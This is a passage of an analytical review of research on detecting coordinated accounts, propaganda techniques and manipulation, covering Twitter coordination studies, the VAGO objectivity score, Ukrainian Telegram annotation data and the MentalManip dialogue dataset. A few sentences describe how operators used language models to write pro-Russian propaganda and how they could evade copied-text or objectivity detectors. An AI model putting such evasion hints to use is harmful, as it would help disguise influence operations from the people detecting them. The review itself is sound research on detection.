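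The other five posts came from a group of eight accounts that almost exclusively retweeted DFRAC, an Indian fact-checking organisation. The posts alleged that Al Jazeera had staged footage of dead bodies in Gaza, but the video showed a student protest in Egypt in 2013. About half of the group's retweets carried this claim, and others carried legitimate fact-checks. The false claim was written in the neutral language of a fact-check, which a toxicity filter does not flag, and the group's median toxicity score was 0.20, below the 0.24 of uncoordinated users.

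A group that retweeted accounts affiliated with Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist organisation, had the highest median toxicity, 0.31, and its members scored significantly higher than uncoordinated users on all six attributes. They wrote of massacre and called for war with Israel, but none of the 12 misleading posts came from this group.

The group was "highly toxic" only in relative terms, since its median toxicity score was well below the usual thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. A filter would have flagged some of its angriest posts, but many of its members' tweets would probably have passed.

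One clear case each of a toxic post without misleading claims and a misleading post without toxicity is enough to show that the two can occur separately. Showing that they are unrelated in general takes much more evidence.

### Are toxicity and misleading claims really uncorrelated?

Elmas and colleagues conclude that a group's toxicity and its number of misleading posts are "mutually uncorrelated". They report a rank correlation of 0.32, too weak to be statistically significant, but the values in their table give a correlation closer to 0.23.

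With only 11 groups, neither figure is very informative. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.32 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a very strong positive one. In a sample this small, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

One of the zeros is also doubtful. A further group of accounts copied and pasted the claim about deleted Israeli posts, but because they copied the text instead of retweeting it, their posts did not meet the rule for inclusion in the 191. Counting that group as having one misleading post raises the correlation from 0.23 to about 0.35. It also changes how the groups divide:

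| | Spread a misleading claim | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **More toxic than uncoordinated users** | 3 groups | 1 group |
| **Less toxic** | 1 group | 6 groups |

This is weak evidence that toxic groups are more likely to mislead. A split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time, but it hardly supports a claim of no relationship.

How the data were selected may also have hidden part of the relationship. The dataset excluded tweets with racist or otherwise derogatory keywords, which are the most likely to get high toxicity scores. Excluding them shrinks the differences between groups and makes it harder to see whether toxicity correlates with anything else.

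Perspective performs unevenly across languages, and Elmas and colleagues warn that its toxicity scores for the DFRAC group, which retweeted mostly Hindi posts, may be unreliable. They also describe this group as the least toxic, but their table shows three groups with lower toxicity. The most striking contrast in the study therefore depends on eight accounts and on scores that may be unreliable.

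Much larger samples do show a relationship between misinformation and harmful language. For *Misinformation and harmful language are interconnected, rather than distinct, challenges*, Mosleh, Cole and Rand (2024) collected 8.7 million posts from 6,832 Twitter users. About 200,000 linked to news sites with a known quality rating, and those that linked to less reliable sites contained slightly more harmful language (standardised coefficient 0.10). Among 14,617 headlines rated by fact-checkers, false ones also contained more harmful language than true ones (coefficient 0.19). *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* reports a similar association (0.13) between people's exposure to such misinformation and the toxicity of their own tweets.

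A coefficient of 0.10 means that the site's reliability explains about 1 percent of the variation in harmful language. A study would need nearly 800 groups to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, so 11 were far too few. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that the link is real but too weak for harmful language to identify misinformation, since most low-quality posts contain none. This supports Elmas and colleagues' advice that toxicity is a poor substitute for checking claims, but not the stronger claim that toxicity and misinformation are uncorrelated.

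### When the coordinated accounts are honest

Several of the 11 groups appear to have been ordinary campaigners. One posted identical tweets urging American lawmakers to press for restraint, using text from a Quaker lobbying organisation's public campaign. Another pasted a request for satellite internet in Gaza during a communications blackout. A third retweeted peace messages from the Ahmadiyya, a Muslim community. Campaigners have long given supporters letters to copy, and a residents' association that did so about Mill Road would produce the same pattern as the forty suspicious accounts.

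*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) makes the more general point that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation. Even in the Quaker case, Elmas and colleagues suspect that a network of bots may have joined a legitimate campaign, because the accounts that posted the tweet had written almost nothing else of their own but retweeted heavily.

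Coordinated accounts retweeted the 12 misleading posts 237 times. If a moderator did not know which posts were misleading and removed the most active retweeters, all 12 posts would have kept some coordinated support even after 30 removals, because the busiest accounts mostly spread advocacy. If the moderator did know, removing the nine accounts that had spread the misleading posts most would have eliminated 19 percent of the retweets and left five of the posts with no coordinated support. Nearly all of this gain comes from the eight DFRAC accounts, which had each retweeted the same five posts.

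### How reliable is detection by behaviour?

Timing can help separate coordination from coincidence. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) measure the average time gap between two accounts' actions on the same item, such as a post they both retweeted. They then draw 100 random sets of times and count how many, *r*, have an average gap at least as short. This gives a probability *p* = (*r* + 1) ÷ 101 and a score of −ln *p* − 1, which averages about zero for accounts that act independently. If only one random set has a gap that short, *p* is 0.02 and the score is 2.9.

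Small groups are much harder to find than large ones. For a group of *k* accounts among *n*, one standard test works only if the average score between members exceeds √*n* ÷ (*k* − 1). Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average above 1, while a group of 11 needs an average above 10. A single shared post adds at most 3.6 to a score, so the members of a small group would have to act together repeatedly to be detected.

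The answer also depends on what counts as coincidence. People retweet breaking news within minutes of each other without any plan, and people in the same time zone are awake at the same hours. Redrawing retweet times across an account's whole active period makes all of this look suspicious. A stricter version draws them from the times when other people shared the same item. This avoids flagging accounts for reacting to news, but it can also miss real coordination.

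Iannucci and colleagues tested their method on 26 of the campaigns in Twitter's archive. It did best on retweets of the same post, where it reached a median F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. However, the researchers supplied the number of campaign accounts to look for, which a platform would not know.

They also found clusters of tightly linked accounts in nearly all the data, whether or not the clusters belonged to the campaign. When they combined seven types of behaviour, median precision was between 0.04 and 0.22, so most accounts in a typical cluster were not known campaign accounts. A tightly linked cluster therefore justifies investigation but doesn't prove there is an operation.

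The comparison accounts also have problems. Seckin and colleagues chose accounts that had used a campaign's hashtags on the same day as the campaign, and some may belong to spammers who coordinate for other reasons, such as promoting a cryptocurrency. Flagging these accounts as coordinated would be correct but would count as a false alarm in the test. The dataset contains the campaign accounts' full histories, but at most 100 posts a day from the comparison accounts, and only from selected days. A detector can therefore tell the two groups apart by how their posts were collected, without detecting manipulation.

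Iannucci and colleagues found that the crudest definition of coincidence worked best, which suggests that these campaigns made little effort to hide their timing. Better-hidden campaigns may be missing from the archive because Twitter never caught them. *TeleTwin* (2026) also warns that language models make surface signals such as copied text easy to avoid, since an operator can now ask for forty versions of the Mill Road comment instead of pasting one forty times.

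### Measuring vagueness in AI-written propaganda

Some researchers have returned to studying the text itself, but they look for something other than hostility. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets in a pro-Russian campaign. They compared this collection, called PROPAGIA, with 2,385 articles from the French mainstream press, but did not measure toxicity.

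A sentence in one article blames President Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles and so worsening an already critical economic situation. The sentence contains no insult, but it uses what propaganda researchers call exaggeration and appeal to fear.

The researchers used VAGO, a program that looks up words in a list of vague terms and divides the number it finds by the length of the sentence. Some of these terms, such as "large" or "good", also count as subjective because people can disagree about when they apply. VAGO then calculates an objectivity score:

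*objectivity = factual markers ÷ (factual markers + subjective markers)*

Factual markers include names, dates and numbers, while subjective markers include words such as "I" and "our". PROPAGIA articles averaged 0.55 for objectivity, compared with 0.74 for the mainstream press, and scored lower on 19 of 20 topics. They were also vaguer and more negative. Quotations appeared in 11 percent of their sentences, compared with 32 percent of sentences in the press.

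The articles partly explain why. The researchers found traces of instructions to a language model on 50 of the 84 sites. One article opened with the model's own checklist of ten instructions, which included condemning Macron and the Ukrainian president, talking about Putin positively and not mentioning other media. A text usually doesn't reveal the intent behind it, but these operators had published theirs by accident. The instruction not to mention other media may also explain the shortage of quotations.

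These averages do not show that VAGO can detect propaganda. The two collections differ in author, purpose and publisher, as Icard and colleagues acknowledge, so the gap could partly reflect how language models write. An honest opinion column might also score low for objectivity, because it is supposed to contain judgements.

The civil Mill Road comment would probably score well for objectivity. It contains a street name and two numbers, so even if VAGO counted "success" as subjective, it would score 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75, almost exactly the mainstream press average. An operator who wanted the same result could add an eleventh instruction to the checklist, telling the model to use many names and figures and avoid words of opinion.

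## Propaganda-technique datasets: from news articles to Ukrainian Telegram

Counting vague words can show that one set of articles is less objective than another, but not which rhetorical device a particular sentence uses. To identify these devices, researchers ask people to mark each stretch of text, or span, that uses one and label it with a technique such as "appeal to fear" or "causal oversimplification". They then train a model to find and label such spans in new texts. This is the main way to look for manipulation directly, and many of the labels apply to polite sentences.

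### From news articles to social media

Early programs for detecting manipulative news mostly gave each article a single label. That changed in 2019, when Da San Martino and colleagues released English news articles with spans labelled for 18 propaganda techniques, as Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues recount in *Framing the Language* (2025). A year later, these labels became the basis of Task 11 at SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams tackle the same language problem. One part of the task was to find the spans, and the other was to name the technique in a given span using 14 categories, some of which merged several rare techniques.

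SemEval-2023 Task 3 expanded the list to 23 techniques and used about 1,700 news articles in six languages. Its organisers sorted the techniques into six groups, such as attacks on reputation, simplification and distraction. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) report in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* that later competitions applied similar lists to memes, diplomats' tweets and parliamentary debates.

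The most ambitious attempt to detect propaganda techniques in social media posts was the UNLP 2025 shared task, a competition held by a workshop on Ukrainian language processing. The workshop did not hold a direct successor in 2026. The *Proceedings of the Fifth Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Conference (UNLP 2026)* (2026) describe a competition on answering questions from documents instead. SemEval has also changed focus, and *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (2025) asked teams to identify the narratives that news articles spread about the war in Ukraine and climate change. The closest thing to a 2026 successor is a corpus by Piskorski and colleagues, which covers 25 techniques in Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian-language Telegram posts.

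### The Ukrainian Telegram posts

Texty.org.ua, a Ukrainian data journalism outlet, supplied 9,557 posts from news and political channels on Telegram, 5,292 in Ukrainian and 4,265 in Russian. It had trained 14 annotators, mostly experienced journalists and analysts, and five of its staff reviewed their annotations.

Texty based its list of techniques on earlier Ukrainian research on Russian propaganda and a focus group of journalists, editors and analysts. The group also discussed which kinds of manipulation might be acceptable during the war, so the list partly reflects a wartime judgement about which persuasion is harmful. The counts below come from Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi (2025), *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation*.

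| Technique | Meaning | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Loaded language** | Strongly emotional words, positive or negative | 4,932 |
| **Cherry-picking** | Using only the facts that support a conclusion | 1,280 |
| **Glittering generalities** | Appeals to words like "freedom" without specifics | 1,206 |
| **Thought-terminating cliché** | A stock phrase that shuts down further thought | 1,158 |
| **Euphoria** | Using good news to lift morale | 1,157 |
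| **Fear, uncertainty and doubt** | Presenting something so as to make people doubt or fear it | 961 |
| **Appeal to fear** | Misusing fear to support a proposal | 750 |
| **Whataboutism** | Answering criticism with a charge of hypocrisy | 393 |
| **Bandwagon** | Urging people to join in because others have | 393 |
| **Straw man** | Refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view | 345 |

A post can have several labels. The annotators gave at least one label to 6,496 posts, or 68 percent, and three-quarters of those contained loaded language.

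The organisers define manipulation as using such techniques to influence an audience "without providing clear factual support". This definition fits cherry-picking poorly, since a cherry-picker does provide facts, as in the civil comment about Mill Road.

### One post from text to labels

*Carousel of Emotions*, Texty's own article about the data, presents several posts and comments on their wording. One post says that Ukrainians will "struggle to survive" because Mykhailo Podolyak, a presidential adviser, has predicted a "severe" winter. It adds that, of course, Podolyak, President Zelenskyy and other officials won't freeze in their warm offices.

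The comments describe "struggle to survive" and "severe" as emotional words, which matches loaded language. They object to "of course" because it presents a statement as too obvious to need proof. This might count as a thought-terminating cliché, though the match is less certain. The comment on the warm offices says the aim is to spread fear and a sense of abandonment by setting the government against the people. That fits the category "fear, uncertainty and doubt", which has a subtype for doubts about the Ukrainian government.

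The post contains no insult, profanity or threat, so a toxicity classifier would probably give it a low score. A fact-checker would have little to correct either, since officials probably do have heated offices.

The competition set two tasks for posts like this. In technique classification, a system decides which of the ten techniques, if any, a post uses. For the winter post, the correct labels might be "loaded language" and "fear, uncertainty and doubt". In span identification, the system marks the manipulative words without naming the technique. Rahman and Rahman (2025), in *Detecting Manipulation in Ukrainian Telegram*, tagged each word or part of a word as the beginning of a span, the inside of a span, or neither. In "will struggle to survive", "will" would be outside the span, "struggle" would begin it and "to survive" would continue it.

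Span scores depend on how many characters the system's spans share with the annotators' spans. Suppose the annotators marked only "struggle to survive" and "severe" (25 characters in English), and a system marks "will struggle to survive" (24 characters). They share 19 characters, so precision is 19 ÷ 24, or 0.79, recall is 19 ÷ 25, or 0.76, and F1 is 0.78. The system gets most of the credit even though it added "will" and missed "severe."

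### The winning systems

Twenty-two teams submitted systems. They had 3,822 labelled posts for training, and the organisers based the final ranking on another 3,824. According to a copy of the task description in CalBlanco's *bot-tech*, the rules allowed only open-source models, except for generating training data, so the results don't show what the best commercial models of 2025 could do.

Team GA won both parts. For technique classification, the team trained Gemma 2 27B, an open language model from Google, to give each technique a score, then chose a separate threshold for each one. This helps with rare techniques, because a model trained on few examples of straw men may seldom score one above the usual 0.5. The team trained several copies of the model on different portions of the data and averaged their predictions.

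To identify manipulative spans, Bazdyrev, Bashtovyi and colleagues (2025) had to change how Gemma processes text. Like most generative models, it normally interprets each word using only the words before it. This makes spans harder to identify, because a phrase like "of course", harmless in most posts, is suspicious in this one only because of the words that follow. *Transforming Causal LLM into MLM Encoder for Detecting Social Media Manipulation* describes how they converted the model to use the words on both sides. They trained it to fill in missing words in Ukrainian and Russian news, and then on the labelled posts.

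GA's F1 was 0.494 for techniques and 0.641 for spans. The second-best scores were 0.470 and 0.605.

A program that flags every post for every technique provides a baseline for these scores. If a technique appears in a share *p* of posts, this program has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*). The average over the ten techniques is about 0.21, so GA's system had clearly learned something. But a simpler method also scored well above this baseline. In *Hidden Persuasion*, Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych (2025) scored 0.41 with a small program that used features such as a post's length and its similarity to labelled examples. Their full system, built around a version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.45 on the same test posts.

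These scores probably overstate how well the systems would handle future posts. The organisers split the data without separating channels or dates, so a system could train and test on posts from the same channel about the same event. Khandoga and colleagues, who came fourth in both parts, suspect that their models lacked exposure to wartime slang, such as new words for draft dodgers and badly trained conscripts. When they added posts written or paraphrased by another language model to their training data, the score fell from 0.42 to about 0.36.

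Neither Texty nor the organisers report how often annotators agreed. A system could therefore score 0.49 because it makes many mistakes or because journalists would disagree about many of the posts.

### Techniques that a toxicity classifier might catch

Some techniques, most clearly name-calling, are rude by nature. Loaded language often includes insults or swearing. One of Texty's examples opens with an expletive, and another calls a woman a bastard. Whataboutism and appeals to fear can be hostile or polite. Causal oversimplification, which blames a complex problem on one cause, and the false dilemma, which offers two choices when there are more, need no hostile words.

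The 2020 SemEval data offer some support for this division. In *SocCogCom at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Krishnamurthy, Gupta and Yang (2020) used a program to estimate the intensity of joy, anger, fear and sadness in 1,043 labelled spans, and how positive each span sounded overall. Loaded language was associated with more anger, fear and sadness. Only two techniques, causal oversimplification and the black-and-white fallacy (also called the false dilemma), had no significant correlation with any of the five measures.

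This finding is tentative. Each of the two techniques accounted for less than 3 percent of the spans, or about thirty at most, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship. The correlation between causal oversimplification and anger was 0.046, just short of significance. Emotional intensity is also different from toxicity. Even name-calling had no significant correlation with anger, perhaps because a label of one or two words gives the program little to measure.

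Krishnamurthy and colleagues' detector did much better on the ruder techniques. Its F1 was 0.67 for name-calling and above 0.7 for loaded language, but 0.27 for the black-and-white fallacy and 0.06 for causal oversimplification. It was weakest on the manipulation that a toxicity classifier misses, which is where a technique detector is most useful.

The Ukrainian results are less clear-cut. Texty's list doesn't include name-calling, causal oversimplification or false dilemmas, but its ten techniques vary in how often they are likely to involve rude language. The middle column below is a judgement based on the techniques' definitions, and the scores come from Akhynko and colleagues.

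| Technique | Likely to be rude? | F1 | F1 if every post is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loaded language** | Often | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| **Fear, uncertainty and doubt** | Sometimes | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| **Appeal to fear** | Sometimes | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| **Whataboutism** | Sometimes | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| **Glittering generalities** | Seldom | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| **Euphoria** | Seldom | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| **Cherry-picking** | Seldom | 0.47 | 0.24 |
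| **Thought-terminating cliché** | Seldom | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| **Straw man** | Seldom | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| **Bandwagon** | Seldom | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Glittering generalities are almost always polite, but the system detected them well, presumably because they use recognizable words such as "freedom" and "justice". Performance seems to depend on whether a technique has its own vocabulary. Loaded language does, but its score is less impressive than it looks because flagging every post would achieve 0.68.

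Techniques that depend on the structure of an argument are harder for both people and programs to recognise. Piskorski and colleagues report that their annotators struggled most with whataboutism, red herrings, false equivalence, straw men, oversimplification and deliberate vagueness. To recognise a straw man, for example, a reader has to know what the opponent actually said, which a short Telegram post may not include.

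The score of 0.47 for cherry-picking is surprisingly high for a technique that works by leaving facts out. The annotators were journalists who followed the war and may often have known what was missing. The model had only the post, so it probably learned how cherry-picked posts tend to be worded. It might well flag the civil Mill Road comment for its wording, but it would then also flag the same words in the town where crashes really had risen.

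### Why one classifier can have two very different averages

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists that is part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. The tool includes a classifier that looks for 23 propaganda techniques. Across nine languages, the classifier averaged a macro F1 of 0.237 and a micro F1 of 0.418.

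A macro average, the mean of the F1 scores for each technique, gives a technique with ten examples as much weight as one with a thousand. For a micro average, researchers first add up the correct flags, false alarms and misses for all the techniques. They then calculate a single F1 from the totals:

*F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)*

An invented detector with two techniques shows how far apart the averages can be.

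| | Examples | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loaded language** | 900 | 720 | 180 | 180 | 0.80 |
| **Causal oversimplification** | 100 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 0.13 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 730 | 220 | 270 | 0.75 |

The macro F1 is the mean of 0.80 and 0.13, or 0.47. The micro F1 is 0.75, because nine-tenths of the examples are loaded language. The micro F1 alone does not show that the detector misses nine in ten oversimplifications.

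The gap between Milner and colleagues' two figures suggests that their classifier performs much better on common techniques than on rare ones. The macro average is the better guide to polite manipulation because it gives rare techniques that depend on argument as much weight as common ones, though separate scores for each technique are better still.

Neither figure measures the best that current technology can do. The tool dates from 2026, but Milner and colleagues took its classifier from work published in 2023 and 2024. The classifier's training data also did not include three of the nine languages.

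### Large language models

Khandoga and colleagues note that only one of 27 teams tried a generative language model in 2020, and that this team went back to a BERT-type model. Generative models dominated the field by 2025, although Rahman and Rahman still came third in technique classification with XLM-RoBERTa, a BERT-type model from 2019.

These systems were all trained for the task. Piskorski and colleagues tested five general-purpose models with only a prompt and no examples. They asked for the six broad groups, which should be easier to identify than the 25 techniques. Even so, macro F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.29 and micro F1 from 0.25 to 0.40. When the researchers asked about one group at a time, the models scored 0.33 to 0.50 on manipulative wording, but only 0.14 to 0.39 on simplification and 0.08 to 0.28 on distraction.

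The researchers also trained a separate BERT-type model for each language to recognise all 25 techniques. The models' macro F1 scores were 0.24 for Bulgarian, 0.23 for Polish and 0.07 for Russian, which had the least training data. Results for individual techniques are unreliable because the test sets were small. The Polish set contained only two sentences with causal oversimplification.

The five general-purpose models, which include GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models would probably do better, especially if they were given the whole debate instead of isolated sentences. The size of the improvement is harder to predict because the scores measure agreement with the annotators, so a model would score lower for correctly recognising an oversimplification that they had missed.

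### Honest speakers use the same techniques

The most serious objection to technique labels is that, even when a model applies them perfectly, they can mark honest persuasion as well as manipulation. Suppose a charity writes, "Without heating, hundreds of elderly people in this city will not survive the winter. Please give today." Someone using the 25-technique list could reasonably mark appeals to fear, pity and time (urging people to act now). Yet if the estimate is sound and the need is urgent, the charity has given readers good reasons to donate. The Telegram post about the warm offices also uses fear of that winter, but to turn readers against their government.

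Appeals to authority and appeals to values are both on the list of propaganda techniques, but both can be part of rational persuasion. An editorial that cites doctors appeals to authority, and a campaigner for disabled people's rights appeals to values.

Some definitions try to exclude honest uses. Texty defines an appeal to fear as the *misuse* of fear, and requires glittering generalities to lack specific information. Under such definitions, a correct label amounts to a criticism. But, as with fear speech, the annotator then has to judge whether the fear is justified, and a model trained on the labels may learn only what fearful language looks like. The definition of loaded language, by far the most common label, doesn't exclude honest uses.

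Technique labels are common in ordinary politics. Piskorski and colleagues' annotators found at least one technique in 50 percent of the sentences from the Bulgarian parliament and 46 percent of those from the Polish one, only a little below the 59 percent for the Telegram posts. Members of parliament are not a control group of honest speakers, and the researchers picked controversial debates. Still, when about half of the sentences have a label, a label is weak evidence of anything improper.

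Texty ran into the same difficulty when it trained a model on its data and applied it to popular channels' posts from the summer of 2024. The model flagged 90 percent of the posts from Rezident, a Russian channel that pretends to be Ukrainian, and fewer than 2 percent of those from Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster. But it also flagged about 45 percent of the posts from Trukha, one of Ukraine's most popular news channels, and only 20 percent from Politika Strany, which belongs to a pro-Russian outlet that Ukraine has blocked. Texty counts Politika Strany among the propagandists who imitate balanced media, yet by these percentages it would seem a better news source than Trukha.

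The model's mistakes can't easily explain that ranking. In testing, 91 percent of the posts it flagged were manipulative, and its overall accuracy was 86 percent. *Carousel of Emotions* takes the first figure to mean that the model misclassified only 9 percent of non-manipulative posts, but that confuses precision with the false alarm rate. If 68 percent of the test posts were manipulative, as in the full dataset, the model wrongly flagged nearly one in five non-manipulative posts. The very low rate for Suspilne suggests that such false alarms are rare in dry reporting and more common in emotional posts.

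Texty acknowledges that it analysed the language of the posts and not their content, that emotional wording can be justified, and that there is nothing wrong with being happy about Olympic medals. But it calls its headline figure for each channel a "manipulation level", which many readers will take as a measure of dishonesty.

### Labels as information for readers

Supporters of technique labels can reply that a label doesn't require anyone to remove a post. Milner and colleagues compare the signals in their tool to a nutrition label, which informs people without forbidding them to eat the food. A highlighted sentence can prompt a journalist to ask whether a fear is justified. The tool highlights each sentence in which it detects a technique and names the technique when the user points to the sentence. A slider lets users hide the less confident results.

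This answers the worry about censorship well. A charity loses little if a journalist sees "appeal to fear" beside its winter fundraising appeal and decides that the fear is reasonable. The wording of the label matters, though, because a reader can assess a sentence described as an "appeal to fear", whereas calling it "manipulative" is a judgement of the writer.

The comparison with food is less convincing on accuracy. Shoppers can rely on the sugar content printed on a packet, but a classifier with a micro F1 of 0.42 makes nearly three errors, counting both false alarms and misses, for every correct flag. Professional fact-checkers may learn to allow for these errors, but casual readers may not.

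There is little evidence yet that the labels improve anyone's judgement. Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at a fact-checking conference, who rated their satisfaction with the assistant as a whole at an average of 3.56 out of 5. In separate sessions, journalists and researchers tried it on real material and described how its results affected their views. Their comments led to pop-ups explaining what each classifier measures. To test the labels, researchers would need to compare how well people judge texts with and without them, including some texts that mislead without using any listed technique.

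A label could do the most harm with those texts. If the tool highlighted nothing in the civil Mill Road comment, a reader might take that as a sign that the comment was fair. A note saying that the tool can't check for missing facts would help if people read it.

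## Manipulation in private conversation: the MentalManip dataset and its successors

Telegram channels address thousands of strangers, but manipulation also happens between partners, relatives and friends. Someone who knows the target can exploit guilt, affection or dependence. A conversation may also contain evidence that a public post lacks, because an earlier message can show that a later one is dishonest. Researchers rarely have access to private messages, so they have mostly worked with film scripts, television transcripts, web videos and chats written by language models.

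### Four thousand film dialogues

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of 4,000 two-person dialogues from film scripts. Three college students read each dialogue and decided whether it contained manipulation, which the paper defines as using language to change or control someone's state of mind for the manipulator's benefit. If it did, the students chose from eleven techniques, including denial, feigned innocence and intimidation. They also chose from five weaknesses the manipulator might be exploiting, such as naivety, dependency or low self-esteem.

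The definition of manipulation is broad enough that it could include some rational persuasion. One technique, "persuasion or seduction", covers logical reasoning that lowers someone's defences.

The students agreed fairly well on whether a dialogue was manipulative, with a kappa of 0.60, and the majority labeled 70 percent of the dialogues manipulative. They agreed less on the details. At least two students chose the same technique in 76 percent of the manipulative dialogues, but the same weakness in only 26 percent.

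The main test used 583 dialogues on which all three students had agreed. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, got 66 percent right, less than the 68 percent it would have got by calling every dialogue manipulative. Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, flagged 574 of the 583 as manipulative. Training it on other MentalManip dialogues raised its accuracy from 70 to 77 percent.

GPT-4 Turbo also flagged 312 of the 899 dialogues that all three students considered harmless. Wang and colleagues noticed that the model tended to misclassify profanity as manipulation.

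### Does training on toxicity data help?

Wang and colleagues also trained models on seven existing datasets about toxicity or mental health, then tested whether the models could detect manipulation. The training barely changed Llama-2-13B's results. It flagged at least 98 percent of the manipulative dialogues whichever dataset it was trained on, and its accuracy stayed between 69 and 73 percent. The model had flagged nearly everything before the training too, so the result is weak evidence about whether training on toxicity data helps a model detect manipulation.

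The results for RoBERTa, a smaller model from 2019, are more informative because they show, in effect, how often a detector built for another purpose flags manipulative dialogues. The percentages below are approximate and calculated from the published precision and recall.

| RoBERTa's training data | Manipulative dialogues flagged | Other dialogues flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MDRDC** (malevolent Twitter threads) | 75% | 56% | 0.60 |
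| **ToxiGen** (machine-written hate speech) | 86% | 74% | 0.56 |
| **ToxiChat** (offensive Reddit exchanges) | 33% | 19% | 0.48 |
| **Fox News** (hateful reader comments) | 0% | 0% | 0.24 |
| **DetexD** ("delicate" forum posts) | 22% | 11% | 0.42 |
| **Dreaddit** (posts about stress) | 21% | 7% | 0.42 |
| **SDCNL** (posts about depression and suicide) | 82% | 82% | 0.49 |
| **MentalManip** | 90% | 53% | 0.70 |

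A detector that had learned nothing relevant would flag manipulative and non-manipulative dialogue equally often, as the one trained on SDCNL did. Training on three of the four toxicity datasets produced gaps of 12 to 19 percentage points between the two rates, so toxicity and manipulation overlap somewhat in film dialogue. But training on posts about stress produced a gap of 14 points, so part of the overlap may come from emotional language in general. Training on MentalManip produced a gap of 37 points.

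Toxicity labels are therefore a poor substitute for manipulation labels, but they could still be a useful supplement. Wang and colleagues did not try the common approach of training a model on toxicity first and then on manipulation. They also softened profanity before the students saw the dialogues, which removed some of the wording that toxicity detectors rely on. They had chosen many of the dialogues with a filter meant to separate manipulation from ordinary toxicity, so the harmless dialogues may have been unusually hard to tell apart from the manipulative ones.

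Format may also matter. ToxiGen consists of single statements, while MentalManip's dialogues average 6.5 turns. RoBERTa got its best result with MDRDC, which had the longest conversations of the seven datasets. Wang and colleagues left out an eighth dataset, on condescension, because its texts were too long for RoBERTa. This omission is unfortunate because condescension is close to shaming or belittlement, one of the eleven techniques.

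### A calm exchange about a loan

An invented example shows why single messages can be uninformative. Tom owes Leila £400. On Monday, he writes that he will pay her back on Friday. On Friday, she asks for the money, and he replies, "I don't remember saying Friday." She says she was counting on it. He writes, "If that upset you, it wasn't intentional. You've had a lot on your mind lately." Leila apologises for bothering him.

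Tom's sentences contain no insults, threats or rude words, so a toxicity classifier would probably give them all low scores. In MentalManip's terms, he uses denial when he pretends to be confused about Leila's concern, and feigned innocence when he implies that any harm was accidental. His last remark encourages her to doubt her own memory.

Suppose that on Monday Tom had promised to pay her back the *following* Friday. His replies would then be honest, and his last remark might be kind. Only Monday's message would have changed. A detector given the whole conversation could find the promise, whereas the missing crash figures in the Mill Road case were outside the text. But the detector still couldn't identify whether Tom had really forgotten his promise.

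Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What People Choose Not to Say*, show how much a detector can lose without this context. They cut 29,480 clips of at most 12 seconds from films and recordings of games in which players hide their roles. A model has to decide whether the speaker is, for example, telling the whole truth, withholding part of it or making something up. In a clip from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky tells a man she has something to sell him. This is true, but she deliberately leaves out what it is, and a viewer can learn that only from the rest of the story.

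Two people who had the full evidence for 100 clips agreed on the labels with a kappa of 0.78. The best model without special training, which had only the clips, reached a macro F1 of 0.24. Nobody tested people on the clips alone, so these results don't show that people are better at the task.

Training raised the macro F1 of another model, Qwen3-Omni, from 0.24 to 0.39, mostly because the model got better at recognising full disclosure, evasion and angry denials. But it caught only 16 percent of truthful withholding, down from 47 percent. After training, it labelled more than half of all clips as full disclosure, so it probably mislabelled many partial truths as complete ones.

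### Controlling messages without toxic words

In an abusive relationship, the relevant context can stretch over months. For *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 6,171 chats about 200 fictional cases of abuse, based partly on official British reviews of domestic homicides. In one chat, a man asks a woman for a photo to prove she is on the bus, tells her to share her location and mentions the exact time he saw her online. A request for a photo or a location can be ordinary between partners, but together these messages amount to surveillance.

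Lyu and colleagues added abusive wording to some of the men's messages, yet the chats' average Detoxify toxicity score was only 0.17. In a smaller comparison, leaving out the added wording reduced the average from 0.144 to 0.038 but barely changed language models' ratings of the chats' overall quality. This shows that a chat can depict abuse with almost no toxic language, but not that real abusers write this way, since GPT-5.2 may write more politely than they do.

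A detector trained only on MentalManip reached a macro F1 of 0.755 at identifying these chats as manipulative, and it flagged more of them as the abuse escalated. Some of what a model learns from film dialogue therefore carries over to other conversations, at least invented ones.

The researchers also tried training in two stages, first on the synthetic chats and then on 500 real examples, but this did no better on MentalManip than training on the 500 examples alone. The result is weak evidence that toxicity data wouldn't help as a first stage either, although abusive chats are a different kind of data.

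### Reality television and web videos

*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) studies manipulation in group conversations. Its dataset, MultiManip, contains 220 conversations from *Survivor*, a reality show in which contestants scheme to vote each other out. In the paper's method, a language model first lists what each person says and does, including any contradictions, then uses the list to decide whether anyone is manipulating the others and how.

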